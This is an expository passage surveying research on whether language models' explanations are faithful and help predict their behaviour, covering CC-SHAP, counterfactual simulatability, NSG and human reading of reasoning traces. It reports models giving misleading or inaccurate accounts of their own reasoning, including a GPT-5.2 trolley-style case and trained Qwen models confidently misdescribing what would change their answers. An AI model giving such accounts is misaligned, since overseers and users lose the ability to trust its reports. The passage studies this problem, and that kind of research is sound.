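Parcalabescu and Frank propose a measure, CC-SHAP, that compares the parts of the input that influenced the answer with the parts that influenced the explanation. They describe it as another measure of self-consistency, but one closer to the model's inner workings.

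The calculation starts by attributing the answer to the input. The Shapley value of token $j$ is the average change in the probability of the answer when the model is allowed to see that token:

$$\phi_j=\sum_{S}\frac{|S|!\,(N-|S|-1)!}{N!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{j\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

Here $N$ is the number of input tokens, $S$ runs over all sets of the other tokens, and $v(S)$ is the probability of the answer when the model sees only the tokens in $S$. The number of sets doubles with every extra token, so a program estimates the values from a random sample of sets. It then rescales them so that their sizes add up to 1:

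$$r_j=\frac{\phi_j}{\sum_i|\phi_i|}$$

Next, the program attributes the explanation to the input in the same way. It does this separately for each of the explanation's $T$ tokens and averages the results:

$$c_j=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_j^{(t)}$$

Finally, it compares the two lists of weights by cosine similarity, which ranges from −1 for opposite weights to 1 for weights in the same proportions.

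Suppose the bank's answer depends mostly on debt, with weights of 0.6 on the applicant's debt, 0.3 on income and −0.1 on years in the job. The explanation has two tokens, whose weights on the same inputs are (0.2, 0.7, 0.1) and (0.4, 0.5, 0.1). These average (0.3, 0.6, 0.1), so the explanation depends mostly on income. CC-SHAP is then 0.35/0.46, or about 0.76.

CC-SHAP does not account for the explanation's meaning. If the debt figure had the most influence on both the answer and the wording of the letter, the letter would score high for self-consistency even if it misled the applicant by saying that debt played no part.

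On the three tasks that Parcalabescu and Frank report in most detail, models' average CC-SHAP scores ranged from −0.21 to 0.35. GPT-2's chains of thought had the highest average, on a two-option task where its accuracy was 49%. The scores hardly changed between runs, even when the explanations did, because the influence of each input token stayed almost the same. A stable CC-SHAP score therefore does not mean that readers get a stable explanation.

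Parcalabescu and Frank did not run a study with people because they argued that nobody can judge whether an explanation matches how a model with billions of parameters works. But people can still try to predict the model's answers.

### Inferring other answers from an explanation

*Do Models Explain Themselves?* bases its measure, counterfactual simulatability, on readers' predictions of how a model will answer related questions. Suppose a model answers "yes" to "Can eagles fly?" and explains that "all birds can fly". A reader would infer that it also answers "yes" to "Can penguins fly?" If it answers "no", it is right about penguins, but its explanation has misled the reader about the model.

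To score an explanation, researchers have language models write related questions, and people infer the explained model's answers where they can. Let $C^*$ be the set of questions for which the reader can infer an answer, $h(x')$ the reader's inference for question $x'$, and $o(x')$ the model's actual answer. Precision is the share of inferences that are right:

$$\text{precision}=\frac{1}{|C^*|}\sum_{x'\in C^*}\mathbf{1}\bigl[h(x')=o(x')\bigr]$$

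Generality measures how varied those questions are:

$$\text{generality}=1-\frac{1}{|C^*|\,(|C^*|-1)}\sum_{\substack{x',x''\in C^*\\ x'\ne x''}}\alpha(x',x'')$$

Here $\alpha$ is the similarity between two questions, measured, for example, by the words they share. If a reader can infer answers to five of ten questions and four of those answers are right, precision is 0.8. If the average similarity between the five questions is 0.3, generality is 0.7. An explanation that applied only to eagles would be less general than one about all birds, but it would not lead readers to infer wrong answers about penguins.

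Unlike CC-SHAP, precision compares the model with a reader. It is high only if the model applies its stated reason to other cases and the reader works out what that reason implies, so a low score can come from a failure by either one.

To limit readers' errors, the study required annotators to pass an exam and told them to infer an answer only if the explanation logically implied one. They still disagreed. For example, one explanation compared the lifespans of monkeys and humans, and annotators had to judge whether it implied an answer to whether turtles can outlive sharks. Some thought it did, since it showed that the model compares lifespans. Others thought it did not, since it gave no lifespan for turtles or sharks.

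On yes-or-no questions about general knowledge, precision was about 77% for GPT-3.5's explanations and 81% to 84% for GPT-4's. As a check, the researchers made models defend the answer they had rejected, and precision fell from 83% to 38%. The study had no baseline without explanations, but Hong and Roth included one, as did *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), which compares two forms of explanation.

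The measure is also harder to apply to longer answers. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) gives the example of a model explaining that a news summary should include the key event. A reader could expect the model's summary of an article on the opening of the Paris Olympics to mention the ceremony, but could not predict the wording.

### Precision and plausibility

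*Do Models Explain Themselves?* also had people rate how plausible the explanations were. The correlation between precision and plausibility was 0.012, or 0.021 when calculated from ranks. The study concludes that training models to write explanations people like may not help people predict the models' behavior.

The conclusion may be right, but the test was weak. The researchers calculated each correlation from only four explanations of the same question and then averaged across questions. They argue that noise cannot account for the result, because different people's plausibility ratings correlated at about 0.38. But that figure reflects only the noise in plausibility, and noise in precision could also hide a modest relationship. For the general-knowledge questions, each explanation's precision came from about six related questions on average. If its true precision were 80%, the measured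 value would typically be off by about 16 points, more than the difference between the best and worst of the four types of explanation.

### Prediction as a defence of faithfulness tests

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, offer perhaps the best reply to the criticism that tests of behavior cannot measure faithfulness. They reason that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict the model's behavior on related inputs, a standard similar to the one researchers already use to judge attribution methods such as LIME. An explanation that improves these predictions contains information about how the model decides, even if nobody has examined the model's internals.

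In their test, a predictor sees a question, the model's answer and a related question, and predicts the second answer with and without the model's explanation. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

$$\text{NSG}=\frac{\text{accuracy with explanation}-\text{accuracy without}}{1-\text{accuracy without}}$$

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, on 7,000 pairs of questions. Most pairs concerned patients, employees or bank customers, and the two cases in a pair differed in at most two details. For every model, explanations raised the accuracy of predictions about its answers, by 4 to 11 percentage points. Normalized simulatability gain (NSG), which divides the increase in accuracy by the largest increase possible, ranged from 11% to 37%. For example, if accuracy rises from 70% to 80%, NSG is 0.10/0.30,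 or 33%.

Any sensible explanation might have helped, whether or not it described the model's own reasoning. To test this, the researchers replaced each explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer. The model's own explanations did better in all five model families, but only by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points of NSG. By these figures, another model's explanation delivered around 90% of the benefit. The difference is evidence that models have some self-knowledge. But a large gain in prediction does not refute Parcalabescu and Frank, because it mostly reflects information that an outsider could have supplied. The source of that information matters less to a loan applicant who only wants to know what the bank's model would decide.

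Between 5% and 15% of the explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five predictors got the related answer wrong after reading them. In one case, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car run over four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it would not take active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve.

### A limit set by unstable answers

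Mayne and colleagues also measured how much a model's inconsistency limits prediction. They had two models answer the same questions many times and considered an ideal predictor that always picks the model's most common answer to each question. If a model's answers vary at random, no predictor can do better on average.

| Model | Highest possible NSG | Measured NSG |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 77.8% | 35.6% |
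| Gemma 3 27B | 91.0% | 34.9% |

Nobody can perfectly predict a model that keeps changing its answer, so stability is necessary in this limited sense. But Gemma, the more predictable model, did not have a higher measured score than Qwen. Both scores were far below their limits, so most of the predictors' errors had causes other than instability. Two models are too few to establish how stability and prediction are related in general.

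### A language model in place of the reader

All the predictors in that study were language models. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* checked whether a language model could reasonably replace a human predictor, using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. On the general-knowledge questions, kappa was 0.50 between two people and 0.49 between GPT-4 and a person. When the task was to choose the better of two replies, the figures were 0.27 and 0.30. GPT-4 therefore agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other, but GPT-4 and the people were all following the same strict rules of inference.

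The gap was wider in the study by Hong and Roth, where people simply predicted GPT-4's answers. Explanations raised people's accuracy by only two percentage points, but raised a weaker language model's by about 30 points and a stronger one's by about 15, averaged over three models whose answers were explained. Part of the difference may come from the scoring. People had to guess every time, while the language models could decline to infer an answer, which apparently counted as an error. An explanation could therefore raise the language models' scores just by prompting them to answer more often.

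As with descriptions of SAE features, a language model can test whether an explanation contains useful information, but it cannot show what people miss, misread or already believe. Its score also does not reflect any differences between readers.

### Training for consistent explanations

Researchers can make a model's explanations fit its behavior better by changing either the explanations or the behavior. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Hase and Potts, 2026) describes earlier work that trained a model to reason about new questions in line with its original explanation. Hase and Potts instead aim to change the explanation while keeping the answers stable.

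One training method adds a cue to a question, such as a claim that a Stanford professor favours a certain answer. A second language model reads the first model's chain of thought and predicts what the first model would answer without the cue. If the prediction is wrong, the first model rewrites its reasoning, for example to say that the professor's view influenced its answer, until the prediction succeeds or ten attempts have failed. Training then favours the successful reasoning over the unsuccessful version. This allows the model to keep deferring to professors as long as its reasoning says so.

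Hase and Potts scored how well the second model could detect the influence of a cue with

$$G=\sqrt{\text{share of influenced answers detected}\times\text{share of other answers cleared}}$$

Training improved this score by 35 points for gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, but improved the accuracy of predictions by only 2 points on varied questions without cues. It also didn't help with cues that argued against an answer rather than for one. The model had learned to disclose one kind of influence on its answers, which is useful for monitoring but does little to make its behavior predictable overall.

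*Self-CTRL* (2026) also treats prediction as a goal for training. Its example is a model that refuses a request if and only if the request contains the word "bomb". This is a poor policy, but a model that accurately described it would be easy to predict.

*Would this change your answer?* (2026) reports less encouraging results for explanations of mistakes and unusual behavior in response to open-ended requests, which are less tidy than the patient and employee records that Mayne and colleagues used. Before training, explanations from two Qwen models did not help any of five language models predict the Qwen models' behavior. After training, the explanations helped the weaker predictors but made the stronger ones worse. The trained models confidently described specific changes that would alter their answers, but were often wrong. An average over all the predictors could have hidden the harm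 to the stronger ones. Neither this evaluation nor the one by Hase and Potts used human predictors.

### People reading reasoning traces

Newer models often write a long chain of thought, or reasoning trace, before they answer. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) asked whether the traces most useful for training other models are also the easiest for people to follow. They trained four small models to answer questions about which events overlapped in time, using four types of trace: originals from the reasoning model DeepSeek R1, summaries of these, explanations written after the answer, and short correct traces generated by a program. Training on the original R1 traces gave the highest accuracy for three of the four models.

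They also showed each type of trace to a separate group of 25 people, who rated five examples on a five-point scale.

| Type of trace | "I could follow each step" | Mental demand |
|---|---|---|
| Original R1 | 3.46 | 4.65 |
| Summary of R1 | 4.54 | 2.87 |
| Explanation after the answer | 4.28 | 2.92 |
| Generated by a program | 4.84 | 2.31 |

People found the R1 traces hardest to follow and the program's traces easiest, but the program's traces were among the least useful for training. The traces also differed in length and style, so the study does not identify what made R1's harder to read. The ratings in both this study and *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (2025), an earlier study by the same researchers, measure perceived understanding.

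*ReTrace* (2025), which tests ways of displaying traces, asks readers more demanding questions, such as what the model's main strategy was and at which step it became confident. These questions test whether people understand the text. *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg, 2025) tests whether the text helps people understand how the model produced it.

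In one study, researchers removed one sentence at a time from reasoning traces by DeepSeek R1 and Qwen 3 and recorded whether a later sentence changed when the model rewrote it. They then showed 80 people the later sentence and four earlier ones, and asked them to pick the only one whose removal had changed it. Over 50 questions, people were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Even when at least half of the participants chose the same sentence, that choice was right only about 40% of the time.

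One question concerned a man who runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week. The later sentence was "Each sprint is 60 meters." The right choice was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." Without it, the model began to discuss what it should find first. Many readers would probably pick the earlier sentence that gives the length of a sprint, but removing that sentence made no difference, perhaps because the model could still get the length from the original problem.

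The test therefore shows that people are poor at identifying what prompts a model's next sentence, but not that they misunderstand the solution or would fail to predict the answer. Removing the remark about breaking the problem down may have changed only the order of what the model wrote, and a reader who followed the arithmetic would still have expected it to answer 540 metres.
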